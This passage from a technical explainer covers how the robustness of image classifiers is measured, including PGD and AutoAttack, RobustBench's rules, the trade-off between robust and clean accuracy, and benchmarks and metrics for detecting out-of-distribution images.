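| Gradient of the loss | +0.02 | −0.50 | +0.001 | +0.30 |
| After the step | 130 | 57 | 204 | 258 |
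| After the projection | 128 | 57 | 204 | 255 |

The first value went over the budget and the fourth over the brightest possible colour, so the projection brought both back within the limits. The third moved as far as the second, although its gradient was 500 times smaller. An ℓ∞ budget limits each value separately, so changing one doesn't reduce how far the attacker can change another, and even a value with little influence is worth moving. An ℓ2 budget limits the total length of all the changes together, and the attack changes each value in proportion to its gradient.

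PGD can produce a different altered picture from each starting point. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random points around each of several test pictures and found that the final losses were nearly the same. They conjectured that no other attack relying only on gradients would do much better. This was roughly right for their own network. Stronger attacks lowered its accuracy by only a few more percentage points, to 44.0% in Croce and Hein's tests.

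PGD made many other networks look much more robust than they were. One reason is that the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is almost zero when a model gives the correct class a probability of almost 1. The computer may round that gradient to zero, which leaves the attack with no direction to follow. Multiplying all of a model's logits by a large number is enough to cause this without changing its predicted classes. Researchers call this problem gradient masking, because changes to the image that would fool the model still exist but the gradient no longer leads to them.

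Croce and Hein tested PGD on a published CIFAR-10 defence with a clean accuracy of 81.3%. The attack failed because nearly all the gradients were zero. Dividing the logits by a constant, which does not change the model's predictions, made the attack far more effective.

PGD's fixed step size is another weakness. It can be too large to settle on the best change to the image or too small to reach it, and the right value differs from model to model. Running PGD for longer does not solve this, because the loss usually stops rising after a few steps. A researcher who tests a new defence with badly chosen settings will overestimate its robustness, even with a thousand steps.

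### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein built AutoAttack so that testers would not have to choose any settings. It consists of four attacks:

| Order | Attack | How it searches |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Auto-PGD with cross-entropy | Follows the gradient to make the correct class less probable |
| 2 | Auto-PGD with a ratio of logits | Aims in turn at the nine wrong classes with the highest scores |
| 3 | FAB | Looks for the smallest change that reaches one of those nine classes |
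| 4 | Square Attack | Tries up to 5,000 random changes, using only the model's scores |

Auto-PGD adjusts its step size automatically during a run of 100 steps. It starts with steps of twice the budget so that it can explore widely, and it checks its progress at set points. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best result has stopped improving, it halves the step size and continues from the best image found so far.

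The second attack replaces cross-entropy with a loss that does not depend on the scale of the logits. In its basic form, this is

DLR = − (z_y − largest other logit) / (largest logit − third-largest logit)

The horse picture has logits of 5 for horse, 3 for dog and 1 for truck, so its loss is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or −0.5. Multiplying the logits by ten leaves the loss unchanged but raises the softmax probability of "horse" from 87% to within a few billionths of 1. The loss becomes positive only when another class has a higher logit than the correct one. On the defence with the vanishing gradients, Auto-PGD left accuracy at 79.7% with cross-entropy and 41.2% with the targeted version of this new loss.

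The four attacks run in sequence, each only on the pictures that the earlier ones failed to break. This saves time, since one successful attack is enough to count a picture as broken. The final figure is the same as if all four attacks had run on every picture and the tester had kept the worst result for each.

Using several different attacks matters because one that works well on most networks can fail almost completely on another. One CIFAR-10 defence kept an accuracy of 89.5% against the first attack and 0% against the second. Across the deterministic defences that Croce and Hein tested, accuracy measured with cross-entropy Auto-PGD was up to 89 points higher than with the best attack. The largest gap was 70 points for Square Attack, 59 for FAB and under 12 for the targeted logit-ratio attack.

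These tests covered 49 deterministic models from recent papers. For 48 of them, robust accuracy was lower under AutoAttack than in the original paper, and for 13 the drop was more than ten percentage points. Several defences reported to have set records were less robust than Mądry and colleagues' network from 2017.

Researchers sometimes shorten the test to save time. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) omits FAB, which was ineffective against the models in that study, and attacks only a fixed quarter of the test images. Its accuracy figures are about half a percentage point higher than RobustBench's. An error of that size would not hide a broken defence, but it could change the ranking of two defences with similar scores.

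### RobustBench's rules and the defence that prompted a warning

RobustBench runs AutoAttack on every submitted model instead of relying on the developers' figures. It accepts only models that meet three conditions, each of which rules out a way of making attacks fail without making the model much more robust.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) generally needs the model to have non-zero gradients with respect to the image. A defence that rounds pixel values to a few levels, for instance, has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, because its output stays constant under tiny changes and then jumps. This stops PGD but not an attacker who works around the rounding.

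The model must also give the same output every time it sees the same picture. Random steps inside a model make its gradients noisy and robust accuracy harder to define, because the model might classify an attacked picture correctly on one run and incorrectly on the next. A tester can reduce the noise by averaging gradients. When Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients at each step, the accuracy of one randomised defence fell from a reported 52.8% to 26.3%.

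Finally, the model must not solve an optimisation problem each time it classifies a picture, for example by searching for a cleaner version of the picture, because calculating a gradient through such a search is very difficult or takes an extreme amount of computation.

These rules may lead RobustBench to exclude a good defence. Croce and colleagues acknowledge this bias, and also that randomness can help to make a model robust and to certify its robustness. They still prefer a narrower leaderboard with reliable figures, and later findings about one popular family of defences support that choice. These defences use diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise, to clean a picture before classifying it. Talluri reports that their apparent robustness collapsed once researchers calculated the gradients correctly and sampled the randomness properly.

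Even a model that meets the conditions can mislead AutoAttack. A CIFAR-10 defence from 2020 had a clean accuracy of 79.3% and a reported robust accuracy of 52.4%. These are the accuracies it kept under each attack separately:

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Auto-PGD with cross-entropy | 40.0% |
| Auto-PGD with a ratio of logits | 32.3% |
| FAB | 79.3% |
| Square Attack | 20.4% |
| All four combined | 18.5% |

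FAB did not cause any misclassifications. Square Attack was the most effective, which is suspicious because it uses less information than the other attacks. A white-box attacker can do anything a black-box attacker can, so when random search beats gradient-based attacks, the gradients must be misleading. Croce and colleagues then tried a simple adapted attack, running Square Attack from 30 random starting points instead of one, and robust accuracy fell to 7.4%. AutoAttack had exposed most of the original overestimate, but its estimate was still more than double this figure.

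AutoAttack now prints a warning whenever Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points beyond the gradient-based attacks. On a test set of 10,000 images, that means more than 20 additional failures. RobustBench marks such an entry as potentially unreliable and invites other researchers to attack it. If any of them gets a lower accuracy, the leaderboard shows that figure next to AutoAttack's.

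A figure can be inaccurate even when there is no warning. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen published defences whose developers had already tried adaptive attacks. No single strategy would have worked on all thirteen, and they conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. Fixed attacks have also improved since AutoAttack. Talluri describes one that handles cases where one part of the loss dominates another, and it beat AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defences. A low score from AutoAttack is therefore conclusive, but a high score for an unusual defence needs a further attack by someone who understands how the defence works.

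### Where leading models stand, and what robustness costs

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared all 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench's ℓ∞ and ℓ2 leaderboards with ordinary models in July 2026. The table shows the most robust model on each leaderboard and the highest clean accuracy of any ordinary model in the comparison. The last column shows how much less accurate robust models are on clean images, on average, than ordinary models of the same or a similar design.

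| Test | Robust accuracy of leader | Clean accuracy of leader | Best ordinary model | Average loss, similar design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 75.3% | 93.6% | 99.5% | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 87.3% | 95.5% | 99.5% | 3.5 points |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 44.8% | 75.1% | 96.1% | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 62.1% | 78.8% | 91.0% | 8.5 points |

On CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞ and on ImageNet, attacks cause the leading model to misclassify about one in five of the images it otherwise labels correctly. In 2021 the best CIFAR-10 model on the leaderboard had a robust accuracy of 66.6%, so robustness has improved, but slowly.

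RobustBench is no longer a complete record of the field, since its newest model dates from 2024. It also omits some strong results from that year. For example, *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) raised the ImageNet record under AutoAttack by 11.4 points, to roughly 71%, by training a very large network on a web-scale image dataset.

Robust models lose some clean accuracy, but the measured loss depends on which models are compared. The leading robust model on ImageNet is 12.2 points below the best ordinary one, but the two differ in design and training data as well as in adversarial training. Comparing robust models with ordinary models of similar design is fairer. On ImageNet this comparison is also reasonably exact, because Bunzel found a published clean accuracy for the same design in all 30 cases. Across all four tests, however, about half of the matches are to a related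 design. Using only exact matches reduces the average loss on CIFAR-100 from 17.5 points to 14.0, but leaves just ten models.

Even the ImageNet figure of 8.5 points may understate the accuracy lost by a developer who would otherwise use the best available training. Bunzel took many of the ordinary accuracies from models trained with an older recipe, although better recipes exist for the same designs. The average also includes early robust models, which pushes the figure up. The mean clean accuracy of robust ImageNet models rose from 62.6% for those published in 2019 to 77.4% for those from 2024.

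Whether the price is worth paying depends on how often attacks happen. Suppose that a share q of incoming pictures carries an attack, that an ordinary ImageNet model gets all of those wrong, and that every error costs the same. The best ordinary model and the leading robust one then have equal accuracy when

91.0 × (1 − q) = 78.8 × (1 − q) + 62.1 × q

which gives a q of about 16%. The same calculation for CIFAR-10 gives about 7%. Few classifiers face attacks that often, but a successful attack on a security system may cost far more than an ordinary mistake, which would lower the break-even point.

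Overall robust accuracy can also hide large differences between classes. Croce and colleagues found that accuracy on the CIFAR-10 class "deer" fell especially far under ℓ∞ attacks, though not under ℓ2 attacks. They were not certain why, but suggested that the class's features may be unusually sensitive to ℓ∞ changes.

### Between the average and the worst case

Robust accuracy depends only on the worst change within the budget. For a camera with a noisy sensor and no attacker, the probability of failure matters more. Probabilistic robustness measures it. For a picture x with label y, it is

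PR(x) = P[ f(x + δ) = y ], with δ drawn at random from within the budget

This measure is an average over random changes, like corruption error, but it is limited to small changes within a fixed budget, like adversarial error. A tester can estimate it by adding random noise to the picture many times and counting the classifier's correct answers.

*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 229 networks. The table gives its results for three CIFAR-10 networks with the same 18-layer design. The two columns on the right show how often a correct prediction stays correct when uniform random noise of up to 0.03 (close to 8/255) or 0.12 is added to each pixel value.

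| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Survives noise of 0.03 | Survives noise of 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 0.0% | 97.6% | 47.1% |
| On random noise | 94.2% | 0.0% | 99.1% | 70.5% |
| On PGD attacks | 83.8% | 46.3% | 99.6% | 94.9% |

The ordinary network has no adversarial robustness, yet random noise of about the same size as the attack changes fewer than 3% of its correct predictions.

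PRBench also includes a stricter score, the share of correctly labelled pictures on which at least 99% of random changes are harmless. At the smaller noise level, this share is 89.8% for the ordinary network and 98.0% for the one trained on PGD. The ordinary network therefore fails mostly on a minority of pictures, probably those it was already least sure about.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training usually improves probabilistic robustness more than methods designed for that purpose, and suggest that there may be little practical need for those methods. But their measure leaves out pictures that a network gets wrong before any noise is added. Multiplying clean accuracy by the survival rate gives a rough accuracy over all test pictures. With noise of 0.03, this is about 93% for the network trained on random noise and 84% for the one trained on PGD. With noise of 0.12, the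 PGD network does better, at about 80% compared with 66%. The network trained on random noise is therefore the better choice if only slight noise is expected, and it loses almost no clean accuracy.

The figures also depend on the kind of noise. At a level of 0.12, the ordinary network's correct predictions survive uniform noise 47.1% of the time but Gaussian noise only 30.6%. A probabilistic score therefore needs a stated noise distribution, just as robust accuracy needs a stated budget.

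High probabilistic robustness does not protect a network against an attacker, and a weak attack can hide this. One network in PRBench was trained on the most damaging of several random changes to each image. Its accuracy was 33.5% under 20 steps of PGD, which suggests a fair amount of adversarial robustness, but 0% under both an attack with a different loss and AutoAttack.

### Do small budgets represent real attackers?

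A real attacker has no reason to stay within an ℓ∞ budget. Someone who wants a camera to misread a road sign can put a sticker on the sign, and someone uploading a forbidden picture can rotate it, crop it or change its colours. Many such changes are easy to see and far exceed the standard budgets, but they don't change the true label.

Robustness to one kind of change is also a poor predictor of robustness to the worst of several. In Talluri's tests of leading CIFAR-10 models, robustness to the most harmful type of attack was 23.5 points lower than the average across types. An earlier benchmark that Talluri reviews tested 16 models with nine attacks at 20 strengths each. When the attacker could choose the most effective attack, the models did worse than random guessing.

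Raising ε would not solve the problem, because a large enough ε lets the attacker alter an image until its true label changes, as Tramèr and colleagues did with handwritten digits. A norm measures how far the pixel values have moved, which is only loosely related to what people notice.

In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested whether robust models classify pictures as people do, using four ImageNet models with accuracies of 42% to 62% under AutoAttack. They used an image generator to produce 1,008 pictures to which two of the models confidently assigned different classes, such as lion and race car. Sixty people then chose between the two classes. Each model matched their choices about half the time, while the majority choice of other participants matched them about 86% of the time.

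The experiment's design partly forced that result for the models. When two models give opposite answers to a two-way question, only one can match the person's answer, so the average over the four had to be near 50%. Still, none was clearly closer to people than the others. Reznik and colleagues avoided this problem by also testing 17 other robust models that had not been used to make the pictures. These agreed with participants 67% of the time on average, compared with 81% agreement between the participants themselves, so resistance to small changes had not given the models human-like categories.

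Croce and colleagues accept much of this criticism. They describe robustness to small norm-bounded changes as necessary but not sufficient, and warn that a good score on RobustBench does not guarantee safety in real use. The case for calling it necessary is that a change too small to alter the true label should not alter the model's answer, and an attacker with more freedom can still choose a small change. A model that fails the ℓ∞ test will therefore also fail against any white-box attacker who can make those changes.

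That reply is convincing for a model whose attackers can edit individual pixels of its input. It is weaker for a road-sign camera, where the attacker can alter the sign but not the digital picture, and weaker still where nobody has a motive to attack. In the last two cases, the developer could reasonably give up some robust accuracy for better clean accuracy, and should test the model on the stickers, rotations or sensor noise it is likely to meet.

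## Measuring whether a classifier can flag unfamiliar images

Tests of corruption and adversarial robustness measure how often a classifier labels images correctly. An image of an unknown class has no correct label among the classifier's classes, so tests of OOD detection measure how well a familiarity score separates images of unknown classes from images of known ones.

The tester chooses a familiar dataset, normally held-out pictures from the collection the classifier trained on, and several unfamiliar datasets that show other classes. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, these might be handwritten digits, house numbers and photographs of other objects. The detector computes a score s(x) for every picture. The tester then lowers the threshold t from the highest score to the lowest and records, at each step, the shares of familiar and unfamiliar pictures that the detector accepts. The tester reports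 a separate result for each unfamiliar dataset, because a detector that spots digits easily may miss camels.

Most detectors in these tests are post-hoc, meaning they work with an already trained classifier. They do not change its weights, so adding one does not have to reduce clean accuracy.

### Four kinds of familiarity score

The baseline score is the model's confidence, or maximum softmax probability:

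s(x) = max over k of p_k

It assumes that a network is less sure about unfamiliar pictures. But the softmax depends only on the differences between logits. A horse with logits of 5, 3 and 1 and a camel with logits of 2, 0 and −2 both get a confidence of 87%, although the camel produced much weaker evidence for every class. Two other scores keep that information:

maximum logit: s(x) = max over k of z_k

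energy: s(x) = log[ exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K) ]

The horse has a maximum logit of 5 and an energy score of 5.14, while the camel's scores are 2 and 2.14. Both scores depend on unfamiliar pictures producing low logits overall. Training does not guarantee this, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the cross-entropy loss unchanged.

Distance scores ignore the logits and use h(x), the list of activations (output signals) in the network's last hidden layer. The Mahalanobis score measures how far this list is from the average for the nearest class. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection*, give the usual form:

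s(x) = − min over classes c of (h(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_c)

Here μ_c is the average of h over the training pictures of class c, and Σ is a covariance matrix, which describes how widely the activations vary around those averages and which ones vary together. Dividing by Σ gives a deviation more weight in a direction where the training pictures vary little. Suppose two activations vary independently, with variances of 4 and 1. A picture 4 units from the average in the first direction has a squared distance of 16/4, or 4. A picture only 3 units away in the second direction has a squared distance of 9/1, or 9, so it looks less familiar.

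The Mahalanobis score assumes that each class forms a roughly Gaussian cloud and that all the clouds have the same shape. The nearest-neighbour score avoids this assumption:

s(x) = − ‖ h(x) − h_(k) ‖

where h_(k) belongs to the k-th closest training picture, usually after scaling every list of activations to the same length. It assumes only that familiar pictures lie close to training pictures. The disadvantage, according to Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026), in *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*, is that the developer has to store and search a large set of training activations for as long as the detector is in use.

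Activation shaping changes h(x) before the network computes its logits, and then usually takes the energy score. Let S be the sum of all the activations and S_top the sum of the largest ones, for example the top 10%. Three well-known methods are:

- ReAct replaces each activation h_j with min(h_j, c), where the cap c comes from the training pictures.
- ASH, in its scaling version, sets all but the largest activations to zero and multiplies the rest by exp(S/S_top).
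- SCALE multiplies every activation by exp(S/S_top) and sets none to zero.

Here are two invented pictures whose activations both add up to 16, with a cap of 6 for ReAct and the larger half as the "top" for the other two:

| Original activations | ReAct | ASH | SCALE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 10 | 1, 2, 3, 6 | 0, 0, 10.3, 34.2 | 3.4, 6.8, 10.3, 34.2 |
| 2, 3, 5, 6 | 2, 3, 5, 6 | 0, 0, 21.4, 25.7 | 8.6, 12.8, 21.4, 25.7 |

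ReAct reduces the first picture's total to 12 and leaves the second's at 16. SCALE multiplies the first by 3.4 and the second by 4.3. Both therefore favour the picture whose activations are more evenly spread. They depend on unfamiliar pictures tending to produce a few very large activations, so they cannot help with a network that lacks this pattern. Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026) note in *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* that ReAct is based on this observation.

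### AUROC and FPR95 by hand

Suppose a detector gives ten pictures these scores:

| | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Unfamiliar | 0.88 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.20 |

AUROC is the probability that a random familiar picture scores higher than a random unfamiliar one. Five familiar and five unfamiliar pictures make 25 possible pairs. From left to right, the familiar pictures score higher than 5, 5, 4, 4 and 3 of the unfamiliar ones. That is 21 of the 25 pairs, so the AUROC is 84%. A detector that guessed at random would get about 50%.

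The name stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The curve plots the share of familiar pictures accepted against the share of unfamiliar ones accepted as the threshold falls. In this example, the detector accepts 40% of the familiar pictures before it accepts any unfamiliar one, 80% before a second, and all of them before a third. The area is 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 1, which is again 0.84.

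FPR95 is the percentage of unfamiliar pictures the detector wrongly accepts when its threshold is set to accept at least 95% of familiar ones, so lower is better. Here, accepting four of the five familiar pictures would reach only 80%, so the detector must accept all five, which puts the threshold at 0.55. Two of the five unfamiliar pictures score at least 0.55, so FPR95 is 40%.

FPR95 depends heavily on the familiar pictures with the lowest scores. If the picture that scored 0.55 had scored 0.30 instead, FPR95 would have doubled to 80%, while AUROC would have fallen only from 84% to 76%. The two measures can also rank detectors differently. When Krumpl and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 network on pictures from CIFAR-100, confidence had a slightly better AUROC than energy (87.2% against 86.2%) but a much worse FPR95 (60.6% against 51.2%).

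Some papers instead define FPR95 as the share of familiar pictures that the detector wrongly flags when it catches 95% of the unfamiliar ones. In the example, the detector has to flag three familiar pictures to catch all five unfamiliar ones, so FPR95 is 60% instead of 40%. AUROC is the same under both definitions. The difference in definition probably explains why, for the confidence score on CIFAR-10's near-OOD sets, Yahiaoui and colleagues list an FPR95 of 48.2% while the results of Krumpl and colleagues average 58.7%, although both have an AUROC of 88.0%.

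### When unfamiliar pictures are rare

Neither measure depends on how many of the incoming pictures are unfamiliar. This makes detectors easy to compare, but it means that neither measure shows how often a flag will be right. Suppose 1,000 pictures arrive, 10 of them show unknown classes, and the detector has an FPR95 of 40%. At the 95% threshold, it flags 5% of the 990 familiar pictures, or about 50, and 60% of the 10 unfamiliar ones, or 6, so only about one flag in nine is right. If half the pictures were unfamiliar, the same detector would flag 25 familiar and 300 unfamiliar ones, and more than nine flags in ten would be right.

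In general, with a share π of unfamiliar pictures,

share of flags that are right = π(1 − FPR95) / [ π(1 − FPR95) + 0.05(1 − π) ]

Even a detector with an FPR95 of zero, which would catch all 10 unfamiliar pictures, would still flag about 50 familiar ones, because the threshold rejects 5% of them. A developer who expects few unfamiliar pictures therefore needs a lower threshold and should measure the detector at that threshold. A threshold that accepts 99.5% of familiar pictures would produce about 5 false alarms per 1,000, but it would miss more unfamiliar pictures.

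The right threshold depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. In the example, the detector prevents 6 wrong answers but raises 50 needless flags, so it is worth using only if a wrong answer is more than about eight times as harmful as a needless flag. That may well be true of a medical scan but not of a photo album.

### OpenOOD's near and far sets

Researchers used to choose their own unfamiliar datasets, which made results hard to compare. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, set up a common benchmark with nearly 40 methods and these datasets:

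| Familiar classes | Near-OOD sets | Far-OOD sets | Unfamiliar pictures for tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 | 1,000 from Tiny ImageNet |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | The same four | The same 1,000 |
| ImageNet (all 1,000 classes, or 200 of them) | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O | 1,763 from OpenImage-O |

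The near-OOD sets for CIFAR contain small photographs of objects, such as bottles and apples. The far-OOD sets contain handwritten digits (MNIST), house numbers (SVHN), close-ups of patterns (Textures) and scenes (Places365). For CIFAR-10, the benchmark leaves out 1,203 Tiny ImageNet images and 1,305 Places365 images that overlap with the known classes. It also sets aside 1,000 of the 10,000 CIFAR test images for tuning.

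ImageNet's 1,000 classes are so varied that Zhang and colleagues could not easily say which other classes resemble them, so they called a set "near" if existing detectors did badly on it. The gap between near and far results on ImageNet therefore comes partly from how the sets were grouped, unlike on CIFAR, where the grouping depends on what the pictures show. SSB-hard has 49,000 pictures from 980 classes of ImageNet-21K, the larger collection that includes ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The iNaturalist set shows plants, and OpenImage-O shows a wide mix of things.

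OpenOOD also has a full-spectrum version, which adds altered pictures of known classes to the images that count as familiar. The figures below are for the standard version.

### Current results

The table gives average AUROC, in per cent, on the near and far sets. The figures come from Mondal and colleagues and from Yahiaoui and colleagues. Both groups used OpenOOD's networks, ResNet-18 for CIFAR and ResNet-50 for ImageNet.

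| Detector | CIFAR-10 near / far | CIFAR-100 near / far | ImageNet near / far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 88.0 / 90.7 | 80.3 / 77.8 | 76.0 / 85.2 |
| Energy | 87.6 / 91.2 | 80.9 / 79.8 | 75.9 / 89.5 |
| Mahalanobis | 84.2 / 89.7 | 58.7 / 69.4 | 55.4 / 74.3 |
| Nearest neighbours | 90.6 / 93.0 | 80.2 / 82.4 | 71.1 / 90.2 |
| ReAct | 87.1 / 90.4 | 80.8 / 80.4 | 77.4 / 93.7 |
| ASH | 75.3 / 78.5 | 78.2 / 80.6 | 78.2 / 95.7 |
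| SCALE | 84.8 / 86.4 | 81.0 / 81.4 | 81.4 / 96.5 |
| PLF (2026) | 89.5 / 92.4 | 80.8 / 80.5 | 78.2 / 96.2 |
| Aggregated BBAS (2026) | 90.7 / 94.5 | 80.0 / 88.7 | 78.6 / 95.1 |

PLF, from Mondal and colleagues, reshapes activations with a curve made of three straight segments and tunes the curve's seven settings automatically. BBAS, from Yahiaoui and colleagues, records the ranges of many internal signals within groups of similar training images, then counts how many of a new image's signals fall outside those ranges. The aggregated version of BBAS averages this count over the possible classes, weighted by their softmax probabilities.

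No detector does best on every dataset. ASH is among the best on ImageNet's far sets but the worst in the table on CIFAR-10. The two 2026 methods do not beat SCALE on ImageNet, but they do well on all three datasets, which matters more for images that resemble neither CIFAR nor ImageNet.

Detectors have improved much more on far sets than on near ones. On ImageNet, the best result is 11 points above the confidence baseline on far sets but only about 5 points above it on near sets. On CIFAR-100's near sets, every detector in the table is within a point of the baseline or below it.

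One reason may be that many recent gains come from signals that help only with far sets. Early layers of a network respond to edges, colours and fine texture, which make it easy to tell a digit from a photograph but not a camel from a horse. When Yahiaoui and colleagues added signals from earlier layers to BBAS on CIFAR-100, far AUROC rose from 83.5% to 90.0%, but near AUROC fell from 79.6% to 77.1%. PRISM, a detector from Krumpl and colleagues that combines early and late layers, is also weak on near sets. Its AUROC on CIFAR-100 averages 88.5% on the far sets but 74.1% on the near ones, 6 points below plain confidence.

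Results from one network may not hold for another. Yahiaoui and colleagues also tested two transformers, a newer kind of network, on ImageNet. ASH was close to chance on both, with far AUROCs of 51.6% and 44.6%, probably because it was designed for networks whose last hidden activations are never negative, which is not true of transformers. Mahalanobis, the worst method on ImageNet in the table, reached 92.6% and 91.5% on the same transformers. Training the same network design with a different recipe can also change how the methods rank.

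### Known objects in the unfamiliar sets

A detector can be penalized for correctly treating an image as familiar if the test set wrongly counts that image as unfamiliar. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, checked 400 random pictures from each of the commonly used sets of unfamiliar images for ImageNet and found many that showed ImageNet classes. In some cases the labels overlapped; for example, Places has a "hayfield" class and ImageNet has "hay". In others, a known object happened to be in the picture, such as a zebra in the Textures category "striped". More than half the pictures in Places and Species contained a known class.

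These pictures can make a better network look worse. One photograph shows a flying fox, which is not an ImageNet class, but it has oranges in the background, and orange is an ImageNet class. A strong network recognised the oranges with high confidence, which counted as a failure to flag the picture. A weaker network guessed "squirrel monkey" with low confidence, which counted as a success. After Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the pictures with known objects from Species, FPR95 fell by 33.2 points for Mahalanobis and 25.6 for confidence, so these pictures had also hidden part of the difference between the two detectors.

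Contamination lowers the AUROC of even a perfect detector, one that flags every truly unfamiliar picture and treats every picture with a known object as familiar. If a share c of the "unfamiliar" set contains known objects, the detector can do no better than chance on those pictures, and its AUROC is 1 − c/2. The table compares this figure with results for a DINOv2 version of OCO, the detector from *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis* (Dai, Chen and Yu, 2026). OCO assigns classes to several parts of a picture and checks whether that combination occurred in training.

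| Set | Share with known objects | AUROC of a perfect detector | AUROC of OCO | FPR95 of OCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-hard | 41.6% | 79% | 72.1% | 78.4% |
| NINCO | Intended to be 0% | 100% | 81.3% | 57.7% |
| Textures | 25.6% | 87% | 94.4% | 18.4% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% | 98% | 93.5% | 28.6% |
| iNaturalist | 2.5% | 99% | 97.5% | 10.4% |

On SSB-hard, OCO's AUROC of 72% is less bad than it looks, because it is only 7 points below the limit. Even a perfect detector would have an FPR95 of about 40% there. On Textures, OCO scores higher than the perfect detector, which is possible only if it flags many pictures that show known objects. Removing four texture categories that clearly match ImageNet classes lowers the contamination to 20% and raises the limit to 90%, which is still below OCO's result. Higher scores on Textures therefore partly reflect the rejection of known objects in close-up,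 and deserve little weight from developers.

Bitterwolf and colleagues built NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects") to avoid these problems. They chose 64 classes that do not fit any ImageNet label, even loosely. They rejected the Sumatran orangutan, for example, because "orangutan" is one of the keywords for an ImageNet class. They then inspected every picture themselves, with a network's five best guesses on screen to remind them of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and removed any picture that was ambiguous or showed even part of an object from those classes. This left 5,879 pictures.

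NINCO probably still contains a few errors. Among the pictures in it that PRISM most confidently accepted, Krumpl and colleagues found one of a giant clam with a snorkel in the background, and snorkel is an ImageNet class. A larger limitation is that NINCO has only 64 classes, most of them species of animals, plants and fungi. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) lists another hand-checked set, ImageNet-OOD, with 31,807 pictures from 637 classes. Good results on both sets are more convincing than a high average over OpenOOD's five sets.

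### Easy sets, tuning and pretraining

An average over many test sets can hide a detector's failure on hard sets if the others are easy. Krumpl and colleagues tested FeatNorm, which scores images by the size of the activations in one part of the network. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, its AUROC was 95.6% for handwritten digits and 93.4% for house numbers, but 45.6% for CIFAR-10 and 50.0% for Tiny ImageNet. It detected digits well but was no better than chance at detecting unfamiliar objects. Papers should always report near and far results separately, preferably for each set.

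However, images that look obviously unfamiliar to a person are not always easy to detect. On one ImageNet network, Krumpl and colleagues measured an AUROC of 16.5% for the energy score on handwritten digits, which means that a digit usually scored as more familiar than an ImageNet photograph. Bitterwolf and colleagues likewise found that many detectors, including some that did well on photographs, missed simple synthetic images like those a faulty camera might produce. Such images are easy to generate, so there is little reason to leave them out of a test.

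Tuning on test images can also inflate results. Most detectors have settings, such as the cap in ReAct or the number of neighbours, and several early papers chose them using the test images. OpenOOD provides separate images for tuning, which share no unfamiliar classes with the test sets. The problem still occurs, as in one CIFAR experiment where Mondal and colleagues tuned PLF on the CIFAR test images and on part of iSUN, a collection of scenes that was also one of their eight unfamiliar test sets. For their OpenOOD results, including those in the table above, they tuned on the separate images.

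Using separate images for tuning does not remove the problem entirely, because the best settings depend on which unfamiliar images the developer tunes on. Krumpl and colleagues fitted a detector that combines Mahalanobis scores from several layers, and the layer weights were quite different when they tuned it on SSB-hard than on NINCO. A developer cannot know which unfamiliar images will appear after deployment, so a detector that needs none for tuning is safer, even if its benchmark score is a little lower.

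Methods that train on unfamiliar images, such as outlier exposure, should be tested on classes that were not among their training outliers. In the first version of OpenOOD, the training outliers included classes from the test sets. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this silently turned detection into an ordinary classification task.

Pretraining makes it hard to say what counts as unfamiliar. OpenOOD normally requires the classifier to train only on images of the familiar classes, but it makes an exception for large pretrained models such as CLIP and DINOv2, whose huge training sets almost certainly include many of the "unknown" classes. Any network pretrained on all of ImageNet-21K has already seen the classes in SSB-hard, because they come from ImageNet-21K.

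How much this matters depends on the purpose of the test. If the developer wants to know whether the detector can flag a camel when "camel" is not one of the labels, it is fair for the network to have seen camels before. If the concern is objects that did not exist when the network was trained, or a rare disease that appears in no public dataset, a good score on camels is much weaker evidence. Testing for these cases would require keeping some classes out of pretraining as well, which a developer who starts from someone else's trained network cannot do.

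## Deciding whether to classify an altered image or flag it

Suppose a picture shows a horse mostly hidden by fog. ImageNet-C counts only the answer "horse" as correct, while some tests of OOD detection count only flagging the picture as correct, because no training image was that foggy. A system that must either answer or decline cannot pass both tests, so the tester has to decide in advance what counts as success. Researchers use three rules for this, and a detector that does best under one can do badly under another.

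### Three rules for success

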